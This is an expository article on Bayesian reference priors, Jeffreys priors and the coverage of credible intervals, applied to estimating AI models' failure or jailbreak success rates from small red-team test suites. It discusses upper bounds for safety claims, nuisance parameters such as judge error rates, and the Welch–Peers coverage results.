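# Reference priors for AI failure rates estimated from small samples: do credible intervals keep their coverage?

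## Failure rates, intervals and coverage

Safety testers usually send an AI model a set of prompts, count the responses that break a rule, and use the count to estimate how often the model would fail on other prompts of the same kind. A small test leaves that rate very uncertain, and an interval expresses the uncertainty as a range of values. Bayesian statistics builds the interval by combining the count with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before the test. Analysts seldom have beliefs about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) that would convince a sceptical regulator, so they often use a default prior. One such default is the reference prior, which is derived from the statistical model to maximise the expected gain in information from the data about a chosen quantity.

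A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true failure rate, given the model and the prior. This does not guarantee that such intervals will contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests, and whether they do is hardest to determine when there are only a few prompts in each of many categories.

### The rate and its population

A failure rate is the probability that a system fails on a prompt drawn from a stated population of prompts. When the prompts are attempts to make the model break its rules, this is usually called the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an observed attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability has a definite value only once someone has fixed a criterion for success, a distribution over harmful prompts and the conditions of the attack.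 The conditions can change the rate a great deal. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of 160 published prompts, using a high randomness setting, and counted a prompt as a success if any response was harmful. The rate was 0.83. The study that released the prompts had reported 0.31 for the same model with one response per prompt, though it used a different judge (the person, classifier or language model that labels each response as a failure or not).

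The US standards agency NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. A failure rate as defined above describes the broader population, and its intervals are wider than those for the fixed questions because they must allow for the choice of prompts. The population can also consist of responses. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) hold one prompt fixed and ask how often the model's random sampling produces a harmful answer.

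Mixing these populations can make a published number hard to use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of the document Anthropic published with Claude 2, which reports harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the document does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

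Once the population is settled, the simplest model is the binomial. Write $\theta$ for the failure rate, $n$ for the number of prompts and $k$ for the number of failures. If the prompts are independent draws from the population, then

$$P(k \mid \theta) = \binom{n}{k}\,\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

### Two kinds of interval

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this probability and rescales the product to integrate to one, which gives the posterior, the distribution of $\theta$ given the data. Beta priors make the arithmetic easy because the posterior is also a Beta distribution. A Beta$(a,b)$ prior has density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, and after $k$ failures in $n$ prompts the posterior is Beta$(a+k,\,b+n-k)$. The uniform prior, which has equal density everywhere between 0 and 1, is Beta(1,1). After five prompts without a failure, the posterior is Beta(1,6), which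 puts 95% of its probability below a rate of 39%.

A credible interval is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability, such as 95%. At that level, an equal-tailed interval leaves 2.5% on each side, while a one-sided upper bound leaves all 5% above it.

A 95% confidence interval is computed by a rule chosen so that the interval contains $\theta$ in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever $\theta$ is. The standard rule for binomial counts is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri and colleagues apply to harmful outputs. With no failures in $n$ prompts, its one-sided 95% upper bound is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or 45% for five prompts. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains that for a confidence interval the rate is fixed and the endpoints vary from sample to sample, while for a credible interval the data are fixed and the rate is uncertain.

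Real problems have more than one unknown, and those that the model needs but the analyst does not want to estimate for their own sake are called nuisance parameters. Particle physicists have long worked with them. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, want an upper limit on the rate $s$ of some process, but their expected count is $s\epsilon + b$, where $\epsilon$ is the detector's efficiency and $b$ is the background. The Bayesian treatment puts a prior on the nuisance parameters as well, computes the joint posterior, and integrates the nuisance parameters out. The interval for $s$ therefore depends on the prior chosen for $\epsilon$.

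### Coverage at one true rate and coverage on average

Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value, with that true value held fixed. For a rule that assigns the interval $A(k)$ to the count $k$,

$$C(\theta) = \sum_{k\,:\;\theta \in A(k)} P(k \mid \theta).$$

Coverage is a property of the rule that produces the intervals, and it can vary with $\theta$. Bayes' theorem does not require 95% credible intervals to have 95% coverage. Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is Objective*, uses a short play to explain why a Bayesian should still care about coverage. A physicist has paid a statistician for thousands of 95% intervals. Better measurements later show that only 3% of them contained the truth, and the statistician protests that he had guaranteed "coherence not coverage". Wasserman regards coverage as a minimal requirement and concedes that it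 is a weak one. An upper bound of 100% on a failure rate, for example, has perfect coverage but gives no information about the rate.

Average coverage is coverage averaged over a distribution of true values. If that distribution is the prior used in the analysis, a Bayesian interval has exactly the stated average coverage at any sample size. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, prove this in a few lines by changing the order of integration. For binomial counts, with prior $\pi(\theta)$ and with $P(k)$ for the probability of the count before the rate is known, the argument runs

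$$\int C(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta = \sum_k \int_{A(k)} P(k\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta = \sum_k P(k)\int_{A(k)} \pi(\theta\mid k)\,d\theta = 0.95.$$

The last step holds because each $A(k)$ contains 95% of the posterior for its count, and the probabilities $P(k)$ sum to one. For example, with five prompts and a uniform prior, each of the six possible counts has probability 1/6 before the test, and whichever count occurs, its interval contains 95% of the posterior.

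The coverage at particular true rates looks quite different. These are the exact values for that case.

| True failure rate | One-sided 95% upper bound | Equal-tailed 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 100% | 95.1% |
| 4% | 100% | 81.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 40% | 92.2% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| Average over the uniform prior | 95% | 95% |

The zero coverage comes from the lower end of the interval. Even after five clean responses, the equal-tailed interval starts at 0.42%, so it always misses true rates below that. The upper bound never falls below 39%, so it always covers smaller rates, but its coverage falls short at some higher rates, which balances the average.

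The average hides all this because a uniform prior gives rates below 1% only a hundredth of its weight. Coverage in that region could be anything from zero to 100%, and the average would move by at most one percentage point. Yet much of the interest is in rates about this low. Kaur, for example, takes 1% as the working failure rate for frontier models. Exact average coverage would be what an evaluator needs if the true rates of the systems under test followed the prior. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) explains this condition using a laboratory that runs a long series of studies. Its Bayesian intervals have the right coverage over the series if the distribution that generates the true values is the same as its prior. If true failure rates followed a uniform prior, half of all the systems tested would fail on more than half of their prompts.

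Heinrich and colleagues used a flat prior on a rate with no upper limit. They judged the average-coverage theorem to be "of academic rather than practical interest", because large rates dominate the average and physicists care about small ones. They also report the counterargument that coverage curves dip in different places for different experiments, so a community that pools many experiments might be content with coverage that is right on average. They add that most frequentist physicists do not accept this.

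Coverage also varies with the true value when the data are continuous. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed around its true value with variance 1, and the prior for the true value is also normal with variance 1. The 95% credible interval then covers the truth 99.4% of the time if the truth sits at the prior mean, and 41% of the time if it sits three prior standard deviations away. Harris and Breheny say that uniform priors avoid this unevenness. That is true for a normal mean, but the table shows that it is false for binomial counts, where coverage jumps whenever the true rate crosses the end of one of the few possible intervals.

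Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, explains that intervals based on a shared distribution estimated from all the groups in a dataset can have about 95% coverage on average across the groups, while coverage for a group far from the rest comes arbitrarily close to zero. His examples of such outlying groups are students with low ability and counties with high radon levels, which he notes are likely the groups of highest concern. In a red-team suite (a set of prompts written to attack the model), the outlying group would be a kind of attack that works far more often than the others.

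### Why evaluators want upper bounds, and why their samples are small

A decision to release or certify a system usually depends on a claim that its failure rate is below some value $u$. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability, and that a statistical test then produce an upper bound to compare with it. They follow the example of aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than $10^{-9}$ per hour of operation. Such a decision doesn't use the lower end of the interval, which is often uninformative when a test finds no failures. For example, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful responses when they sampled from a model at a moderate randomness setting, and the Clopper–Pearson lower limit stayed at zero.

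Kaur argues that when a test finds no failures, the safety report should give an upper bound on the failure rate. No failures in 520 prompts puts the rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. The statement that testers saw no harmful output is much weaker than it sounds, since a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. For an upper bound, the dangerous error is coverage below the stated level, because it makes a system look safer than the evidence supports. Coverage far above that level is also a problem, because it requires larger tests and keeps some good systems from qualifying.

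Good test items are expensive. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to balance statistical power against budget when choosing the number of items, and notes that outside evaluators are often short of resources (*Best Practice*, 2026). The guidance doesn't cover red teaming, but people who write attacks by hand face the same trade-off. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Position*, 2025) cite a benchmark of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to annotate, and a mathematics benchmark with around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

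Dividing results into categories shrinks samples further. Bowyer and colleagues point out that results from different sub-tasks do not share one distribution, so even a large benchmark should not be treated as one large sample. Decision-makers also want categories reported separately, because a low overall rate can hide one bad category, and Kaur's reporting template has a separate entry for each kind of harm. Kaur calculates that if the true failure rate is 1%, 299 prompts are needed to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. For 50 categories, that comes to 14,950 prompts.

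### Exchangeable outcomes

The binomial model treats the prompts as independent draws with a common rate, but the weaker assumption of exchangeability also justifies using it with a prior on that rate. Outcomes are exchangeable if their joint probability does not change when they are reordered, so that failing only on the first of five prompts is as probable as failing only on the fourth. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes behaves as if a rate $\theta$ were first drawn from some distribution and every outcome were then drawn independently at that rate. The distribution of $\theta$ serves as the prior. The result holds approximately for a modest sample from a large population. Exchangeable outcomes need not be independent when the rate is unknown, because four failures in a row are evidence of a high $\theta$ and so make a fifth more probable.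 Exchangeability is still an assumption about how the suite's prompts were produced and selected, and a batch of paraphrases of one template can violate it.

### A suite of 50 categories with 5 prompts each

Take a suite with 50 categories of attack, such as role-play, translation into a rare language or text in code, and 5 prompts in each. It has 250 prompts in all. The published set of 160 prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined has a similar shape, with 16 categories of 10. Let $\theta_i$ be the failure rate in category $i$ and $k_i$ the number of failures there, from 0 to 5. With equal weights, the suite-wide rate is

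$$\Theta = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\theta_i .$$

Five responses give little information about a single category's failure rate. If every category had a true rate of 2%, about 45 of the 50 would show no failures, and each of those would have a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 45%. Pooling the whole suite gives a tighter bound on $\Theta$, 1.2% if there are no failures in 250 prompts. This bound holds even if the categories differ, because for a given average rate, zero failures are most probable when all the rates are equal. Once failures appear, the total count is binomial only if the category rates are the same.

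The nuisance parameters depend on what the analyst wants to estimate. They are the separate category rates when the target is $\Theta$, and the other 49 rates when the target is the rate of a single category.

A hierarchical model shares information across categories by treating their rates as draws from a common distribution, whose unknown parameters are a second set of nuisance parameters. Bowyer and colleagues use a Beta$(d\mu,\,d(1-\mu))$ distribution, where $\mu$ is the mean rate and $d$ controls the spread. The larger $d$ is, the closer the category rates tend to be to $\mu$. The value of $d$ also determines how much the estimate for one category depends on data from the others, but five prompts per category provide little information about it.

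The judge contributes the last two. Its true positive rate is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected share of flagged responses is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\theta + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\theta).$$

If the true failure rate is 1% and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, the judge flags 2.9% of responses. In a suite of 250 responses, that is about seven flags, five of them false, and it is impossible to tell which from the labels alone. Even if the judge's error rates are the same in every category, the model has 54 unknowns (50 category rates, two parameters for their shared distribution and two error rates) to estimate from 250 yes-or-no labels.

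## How a reference prior is built

A Bayesian analysis of that suite needs a joint prior for all 54 unknowns. Ideally the evaluator would base it on existing knowledge, a process called elicitation. Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, describes this as "a formidable task" in realistic models, because they contain many nuisance parameters that rarely have a simple interpretation. Few evaluators could say what they believe about $d$, which controls how tightly the category rates cluster around their mean, or how that belief should change if the judge's false positive rate were 5% instead of 2%.

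In 1979 Bernardo proposed choosing the prior under which the data are expected to add the most information, a criterion that gives the same answer on every scale. Bayes and Laplace instead used a uniform prior for a binomial rate. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, gives the usual criticism that a prior that is uniform for a rate is not uniform for the square of the rate. If the failure rate $\theta$ is uniform, the probability that two independent prompts both produce failures, $\theta^2$, has a 50% chance of being below 25%. If $\theta^2$ is uniform instead, that chance is 25%.

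### Expected and missing information

The criterion measures information by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ of the same unknown, this is

$$\int p(\theta)\log\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The expected information from a test with results $x$ is the divergence of the posterior from the prior, averaged over the results that the test could produce:

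$$I\{\pi\}=\iint p(x\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,\log\frac{\pi(\theta\mid x)}{\pi(\theta)}\,dx\,d\theta .$$

A prior with all its weight on one value makes this zero, because the data have nothing to add.

Maximising $I$ for the test at hand is a bad idea. With natural logarithms, information is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.69 nats. The expected information from a single prompt is 0.19 nats under the uniform prior. It reaches its maximum, 0.69 nats, under a prior that gives probability 1/2 to $\theta=0$ and 1/2 to $\theta=1$. That prior assumes that the model either always fails or never fails, so one response is enough to show which. Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, explain that the maximising prior for any fixed sample size is typically discrete like this and changes with the sample size.

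Reference priors therefore rest on an imaginary experiment in which the evaluator repeats the whole test $m$ times, independently, and $m$ grows without limit. The true rate would eventually become known exactly, so the expected information tends towards everything that was unknown at the start. *Reference priors for high energy physics* (2010) calls this limit the missing information. For a continuous unknown it is infinite, since an exact real number takes infinitely many digits to write down. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, get round this by comparing priors through differences. Write $I_m$ for the expected information from $m$ repetitions. A reference prior $\pi$ must satisfy

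$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\bigl[I_m\{\pi\}-I_m\{p\}\bigr]\ge 0$$

for every candidate prior $p$, with both priors cut down to the same bounded part of the parameter space and rescaled.

Repeating a five-prompt test $m$ times gives $5m$ prompts, and the limit as $m$ grows is the same as for a one-prompt test. The reference prior therefore does not depend on the number of prompts, as long as they are a random sample. However, the prior is optimal for an endless test, and this optimality does not directly apply to a test of five prompts.

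### One unknown rate

For a single parameter in a regular model, the maximising prior is the Jeffreys prior. Ghosh's derivation starts by splitting the logarithm. Writing $x^{(m)}$ for the combined results,

$$I_m\{\pi\}=\int\pi(\theta)\,E\bigl[\log\pi(\theta\mid x^{(m)})\mid\theta\bigr]d\theta-\int\pi(\theta)\log\pi(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The next step approximates the expectation. It uses the Fisher information,

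$$i(\theta)=-E\left[\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2}\log p(x\mid\theta)\right],$$

which measures how sharply the data from one test can be expected to pin down $\theta$. For large $m$ the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, with variance $1/(m\,i(\theta))$, whatever the prior. The logarithm of its density at the true value is

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{m\,i(\theta)}{2\pi}-\tfrac12\,m\,i(\theta)(\theta-\hat\theta)^2 .$$

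Over repeated samples $m\,i(\theta)(\theta-\hat\theta)^2$ averages 1, so the last term contributes $-\tfrac12$. (In these formulas a bare $\pi$ is the number and $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior.) Putting this back gives

$$I_m\{\pi\}\approx\tfrac12\log\frac{m}{2\pi e}+\int\pi(\theta)\log\frac{\sqrt{i(\theta)}}{\pi(\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

Only the integral depends on the prior. Let $c$ be the integral of $\sqrt{i(\theta)}$ and let $\pi_J(\theta)=\sqrt{i(\theta)}/c$, which is the Jeffreys prior. The last term then equals

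$$\log c-\int\pi(\theta)\log\frac{\pi(\theta)}{\pi_J(\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

The remaining integral is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $\pi=\pi_J$, so the Jeffreys prior gives the maximum. Ghosh credits Clarke and Barron with a more rigorous proof.

The binomial case needs two derivatives. With $k$ failures in $n$ prompts, the log-probability is $k\log\theta+(n-k)\log(1-\theta)$ plus a constant, and its second derivative is $-k/\theta^2-(n-k)/(1-\theta)^2$. The expected value of $k$ is $n\theta$, so

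$$i(\theta)=\frac{n}{\theta}+\frac{n}{1-\theta}=\frac{n}{\theta(1-\theta)} .$$

The square root of the Fisher information is proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$, which is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) density once the constant factor in $n$ drops out. After $k$ failures in $n$ prompts, the posterior is Beta$(k+\tfrac12,\,n-k+\tfrac12)$. The prior is U-shaped because a given number of prompts measures a failure rate near 0 or 1 more precisely than one near 1/2. It puts 6.4% of its weight on failure rates below 1%, where the uniform prior puts 1%. After five prompts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 31% with this prior and 39% with the uniform prior.

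Bernardo contrasts this with an older proposal, the Haldane prior, proportional to $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1}$. The Haldane prior is improper because its integral is infinite, and the posterior is also improper until the data include at least one failure and one success. In the 50-category suite with true rates of 2%, about 45 categories would have no usable posterior.

Beta(1/2, 1/2) scores slightly higher than the uniform prior on this criterion. By the formula above, the difference in expected information approaches 0.14 nats as the test grows, about a fifth of the information in a fair coin toss. The resulting prior also depends on the choice of divergence. Ghosh shows that a family of divergences leads to the Jeffreys prior, but that the chi-square divergence, at the edge of that family, leads to Beta(1/4, 1/4). After five clean responses, this prior gives a posterior mean of 4.5%,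 against 8.3% from Beta(1/2, 1/2). A published comment, *Discussion of "Objective Priors"* (2011), calls the agreement within the family reassuring but reports being "very suspicious" of the chi-square result. Van Biesbroeck (2023), in *Generalized mutual information and their reference priors under Csizar f-divergence*, has since extended the definition to a broader class of divergences.

When no formula for the Fisher information is available, a computer can approximate the prior by simulation. Bernardo's method simulates many datasets at a trial value of $\theta$, computes the log posterior density at that value for each dataset under an arbitrary starting prior, averages the results and takes the exponential. Repeating this over a grid of values gives the reference prior up to a constant. For an exponential model, 500 simulated samples of 25 observations at each of nine values were enough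 to reproduce the known prior closely.

### Nuisance parameters

Maximising the missing information about all the unknowns at once usually gives the multivariate Jeffreys prior, the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. This prior can produce badly wrong estimates. Ghosh describes a case, due to Neyman and Scott, in which many groups of measurements have different means and share one unknown variance. With two measurements per group, the Jeffreys estimate of the variance converges to half the true value as the number of groups grows. Adding groups doesn't correct the error, because each new group adds another nuisance parameter, its mean. With the reference prior for the variance, the estimate converges to the true value.

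The reference algorithm avoids joint maximisation by taking the parameters in order. Let $\theta$ be the quantity of interest and $\lambda$ the nuisance parameter.

1. Hold $\theta$ fixed and find the reference prior for $\lambda$, written $\pi(\lambda\mid\theta)$. In regular models it is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information for $\lambda$.
2. Integrate $\lambda$ out, which leaves a model with $\theta$ as its only unknown: $p(x\mid\theta)=\int p(x\mid\theta,\lambda)\,\pi(\lambda\mid\theta)\,d\lambda$.
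3. Find the reference prior $\pi(\theta)$ for this reduced model.
4. Multiply the two to get the joint prior $\pi(\lambda\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)$.

With more unknowns, the analyst ranks them by importance and works backwards from the least important.

Suppose a judge records whether the model complied with each of $n$ requests, and whether each compliant response was in fact harmful. Let $\gamma$ be the compliance rate and $\lambda$ the share of compliant responses that are harmful. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, give the Fisher information for this kind of two-stage count. The matrix is diagonal, with entries

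$$\frac{n}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n\gamma}{\lambda(1-\lambda)} .$$

When $\gamma$ is the quantity of interest, we first hold it fixed. The factor $n\gamma$ in the second entry is then a constant, so the prior for $\lambda$ is Beta(1/2, 1/2). Integrating out $\lambda$ leaves a binomial problem for the number of compliant responses, so the prior for $\gamma$ is also Beta(1/2, 1/2). The multivariate Jeffreys prior would keep the factor $\gamma$, so its prior for the compliance rate would be Beta(1, 1/2). The mean would be 2/3 instead of 1/2 only because the judge had answered a second question about the compliant responses.

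Step 2 fails if $\pi(\lambda\mid\theta)$ is improper, because the integral then does not define a probability model. The remedy is to restrict the parameters to a compact (closed and bounded) set, carry out all the steps there, and let the set grow. For a normal mean with unknown standard deviation $\sigma$, the conditional prior for $\sigma$ is proportional to $1/\sigma$, whose integral over all positive numbers is infinite. On the range from $1/l$ to $l$ the integral is $2\log l$, and dividing by it gives a proper prior. The prior for the mean is constant on each such set, and the joint prior tends to $1/\sigma$ as $l$ grows.

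A prior can seem acceptable on every bounded set and still fail badly in the limit. In their 2009 paper, Berger and colleagues discuss an example where $\theta$ is a positive whole number and the observation takes one of three values determined by $\theta$, each with probability 1/3. Under a constant prior, a certain two-value set has a posterior probability of 2/3 but contains the true $\theta$ only 1/3 of the time, whatever $\theta$ is. For any single observation, the posteriors from bounded sets converge to the posterior from the full constant prior, but the discrepancy averaged over the possible observations does not go to zero. Berger and colleagues therefore require this average to go to zero as well, and call a prior that meets the condition permissible. In this example the constant prior is not permissible, but a prior proportional to $1/\theta$ is, and its intervals have the correct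 coverage.

### The prior depends on the question

In the two-stage example, an evaluator will usually care most about the overall failure rate, $\theta=\gamma\lambda$. Each response is a refusal, a harmless compliance or a harmful compliance, and $\theta$ is the probability of the third. When $\theta$ is the declared quantity of interest, the reference posterior given by Berger and colleagues is the one that a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior on $\theta$ would produce. The independent priors just derived for $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ give $\theta$ a prior mean of 1/4 instead of 1/2, and they put 19% of the weight on failure rates below 1% instead of 6.4%. The priors differ because the declared quantity of interest differs, even though the data and the model are the same.

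The effect can be far larger. Bernardo was once asked in the Galápagos Islands whether, if all 225 turtles sampled on an island shared a peculiarity, every turtle there had it. Let $N$ be the population size and $n$ the sample size. If the quantity of interest is the number of animals with the trait, the reference prior is uniform from 0 to $N$, and the posterior probability that all have it is $(n+1)/(N+1)$. If the quantity of interest is whether all of them have it, the reference prior gives that hypothesis a probability of 1/2. The posterior probability is then about $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 99.5% for the turtles, whatever the population size.

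The same arithmetic applies to Kaur's example of 520 prompts without a failure if the prompts were drawn at random from a fixed list of 100,000 and each prompt on the list either always triggers a failure or never does. The probability that no prompt on the list triggers a failure is 0.5% under the first prior and 99.8% under the second. Bernardo defends the second answer for the turtles as close to what zoologists would conclude. Using that answer for a safety claim would be reckless, because most of the confidence comes from starting with even odds that the system is perfect. An evaluator who reports a reference analysis has to state the quantity of interest, and a reader has to check that it is the right one.

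The order of the nuisance parameters can matter too. If an evaluator sorts responses into five kinds and cares about the rate of one, there are 24 ways to order the others, each with its own joint reference prior. Berger and colleagues report that all 24 priors give the same posterior for the rate of interest. Their posteriors for everything else can differ, including for comparisons between the other kinds.

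### Independent category rates

Some models escape this dependence, at least for their basic parameters. Berger and colleagues state a sufficient condition in their 2015 paper. Suppose the Fisher information matrix is diagonal, and the entry for each parameter $\theta_i$ is a function of $\theta_i$ alone multiplied by a function of the other parameters:

$$I(\theta)=\operatorname{diag}\bigl(f_1(\theta_1)\,g_1(\theta_{-1}),\ \ldots,\ f_K(\theta_K)\,g_K(\theta_{-K})\bigr),$$

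where $\theta_{-i}$ stands for all the parameters except $\theta_i$. Then, whichever $\theta_i$ is of interest and in whatever order the analyst takes the rest, the reference prior is

$$\pi(\theta)\propto\sqrt{f_1(\theta_1)\,f_2(\theta_2)\cdots f_K(\theta_K)} .$$

The factors $g_i$ drop out because they act as constants at each step of the algorithm, as $\gamma$ did in the two-stage example.

The suite of 50 categories meets the condition if the labels are correct and the category rates are unrelated. A response in one category then carries no information about the rate in another, so the Fisher information matrix is diagonal, with entries $5/(\theta_i(1-\theta_i))$. Whichever category rate is of interest, the reference prior is a product of 50 independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) distributions, one for each category. This is also the multivariate Jeffreys prior, so this model is an exception to the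 problem described above. If the judge's error rates are unknown, each label depends on both the category rate and the judge, so the matrix is not diagonal and the theorem does not apply.

Berger and colleagues also warn that a prior that suits every parameter of a model may not suit every function of those parameters. The suite-wide rate $\Theta$ is such a function, and independent priors can fail badly for an average over many categories.

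### Why a vague proper prior is no substitute

Many analysts avoid these calculations by choosing a very spread-out proper prior, such as a normal distribution with an enormous variance. This guarantees a proper posterior, but Berger and colleagues argue that the guarantee makes vague priors "more dangerous" than improper ones. If a constant prior leads to an improper posterior, the computation usually fails to converge and the analyst notices. A vague proper prior in the same problem produces a posterior that looks reasonable but depends on the arbitrary choice of spread.

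A single failure rate is enough to show this. An analyst who likes the Haldane prior but wants a proper one might use Beta$(\epsilon,\epsilon)$ with a small $\epsilon$. After five responses with no failures, the 95% upper bound is 0.07% if $\epsilon=0.01$ and about $7\times10^{-24}$ if $\epsilon=0.001$. Five prompts cannot support either figure, and the bound comes almost entirely from the choice of $\epsilon$. The software would report it without an error message.

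An absurd result is easy to spot with a single rate but can stay hidden in a hierarchical model. In the later handbook chapter, Berger and colleagues consider group means that vary around a common centre with unknown variance $\tau^2$. The prior $1/\tau^2$ gives an improper posterior here, although analysts commonly use its counterpart for the variance of ordinary measurements. The posterior is improper because the data can never rule out $\tau^2=0$ and the prior has infinite weight near that point. The usual vague proper version of this prior gives a proper posterior, but with almost all its probability close to zero, nearly regardless of the data. In an evaluation suite, a similar prior on the spread of category rates would make the estimated rates nearly equal, hiding a kind of attack that works unusually often. Berger and colleagues recommend $1/\sqrt{\tau^2}$ instead, which does not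 have this problem.

### Can a prior depend on the question?

A reference prior depends on which quantity the evaluator chooses to report, and it can also depend on the rule for stopping the test. A belief about how often a model fails shouldn't change for either reason. Reference priors therefore can't be beliefs, and a critic may ask what the probabilities calculated from them mean.

The difficulty extends to the posteriors. Suppose the model refuses all five requests in the two-stage example. The reference posteriors for the compliance rate and the failure rate are then both Beta(1/2, 11/2). But the failure rate is the compliance rate multiplied by $\lambda$, so it cannot exceed the compliance rate. Both posteriors can be right only if $\lambda$ is certainly 1, which would mean that every compliant response is harmful, and the test produced no compliant responses to support that. Each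 posterior may be a sensible summary for its own question, but together they do not describe a coherent state of belief.

Bernardo proposes reference priors as a convention for scientific communication and says they were never meant to be beliefs. Each one is used to show what could be said about a quantity if prior information were minimal compared with what the experiment could provide. Bernardo treats the priors as technical devices and gives a probability interpretation only to the posteriors. An analyst with real prior knowledge can compare a personal posterior with the reference posterior to see how much that knowledge contributed. The analyst can also include agreed facts directly by restricting the candidate priors to those consistent with them, such as priors with a stated mean failure rate.

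This is a reasonable defence of a reporting standard, but it does not show that the standard is good. *A Pair of Novel Priors for Improving and Extending the Conditional MLE* (2022) objects that reference priors are defined without any claim about the benefits of using them, and suggests that statisticians accept them because the resulting procedures perform well. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) disputes the criterion itself, noting that reference priors maximise how informative the data are but ignore how uncertain the prior is. It proposes priors that combine high uncertainty with low informativeness of the data. Berger and colleagues concede in the handbook chapter that "there is no unambiguous objectivity", and count good frequentist performance among the properties that can justify a default prior.

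Credible intervals are guaranteed exact average coverage only if the true failure rates follow the prior, and Beta(1/2, 1/2) is not meant to describe the failure rates of real AI models. The case for a reference interval therefore depends on its coverage at fixed true rates, which is not part of the information criterion used to build the prior. For one regular parameter, the Jeffreys prior is also a matching prior, meaning that its intervals have close to the stated coverage, but only in large samples.

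## When theory promises coverage

In 1963, B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers worked out how quickly the coverage of a one-sided Bayesian bound approaches its stated level as the sample size $n$ grows. Their result applies to regular models of continuous data with one unknown parameter, where the probability of the data changes smoothly with that parameter. Under almost any prior, the coverage error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so a sample four times as large halves it. Under the Jeffreys prior, the error is of order $1/n$, so the same increase cuts it to a quarter. Berger and colleagues note in their handbook chapter that no other prior achieves this.

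### One unknown

The result is easiest to see for a normal mean. With $n$ measurements of variance 1 and a uniform prior, the posterior is normal, centred on the sample average, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. Over repeated samples, the average is normally distributed around the true mean with the same standard deviation. The 95% upper bound, the average plus $1.645/\sqrt n$, therefore has exactly 95% coverage at any sample size.

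Ghosh extends this to other models by changing the scale. Let $i(\theta)$ be the Fisher information in one observation. For a function $g$, the estimate $g(\hat\theta)$ has a variance of about $g'(\theta)^2/(n\,i(\theta))$, which is about $1/n$ for every $\theta$ if $g'(\theta)=\sqrt{i(\theta)}$. On the scale $\phi=g(\theta)$, the problem then resembles estimating a normal mean, and a uniform prior for $\phi$ gives nearly correct coverage. In terms of $\theta$, that prior has density $\sqrt{i(\theta)}$, which is the Jeffreys prior. For a failure rate, the scale is $\phi=2\arcsin\sqrt\theta$.

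Under another prior $\pi$, the coverage of a 95% upper bound is approximately

$$0.95+\frac{0.103}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{1}{\pi(\theta)}\,\frac{d}{d\theta}\left[\frac{\pi(\theta)}{\sqrt{i(\theta)}}\right],$$

where 0.103 is the height of the standard normal density at 1.645. The correction vanishes for every $\theta$ only if $\pi$ is proportional to $\sqrt{i(\theta)}$. A uniform prior on a failure rate makes it $0.103\,(\tfrac12-\theta)/\sqrt{n\theta(1-\theta)}$. With 100 prompts and a true rate of 10%, that is 1.4 percentage points, so the upper bound has about 96.4% coverage if we smooth over the jumps that come from whole-number counts. The 95% lower bound has about 93.6%. The uniform prior pulls the whole posterior towards 50%, which makes the upper bound safer and the lower bound less safe.

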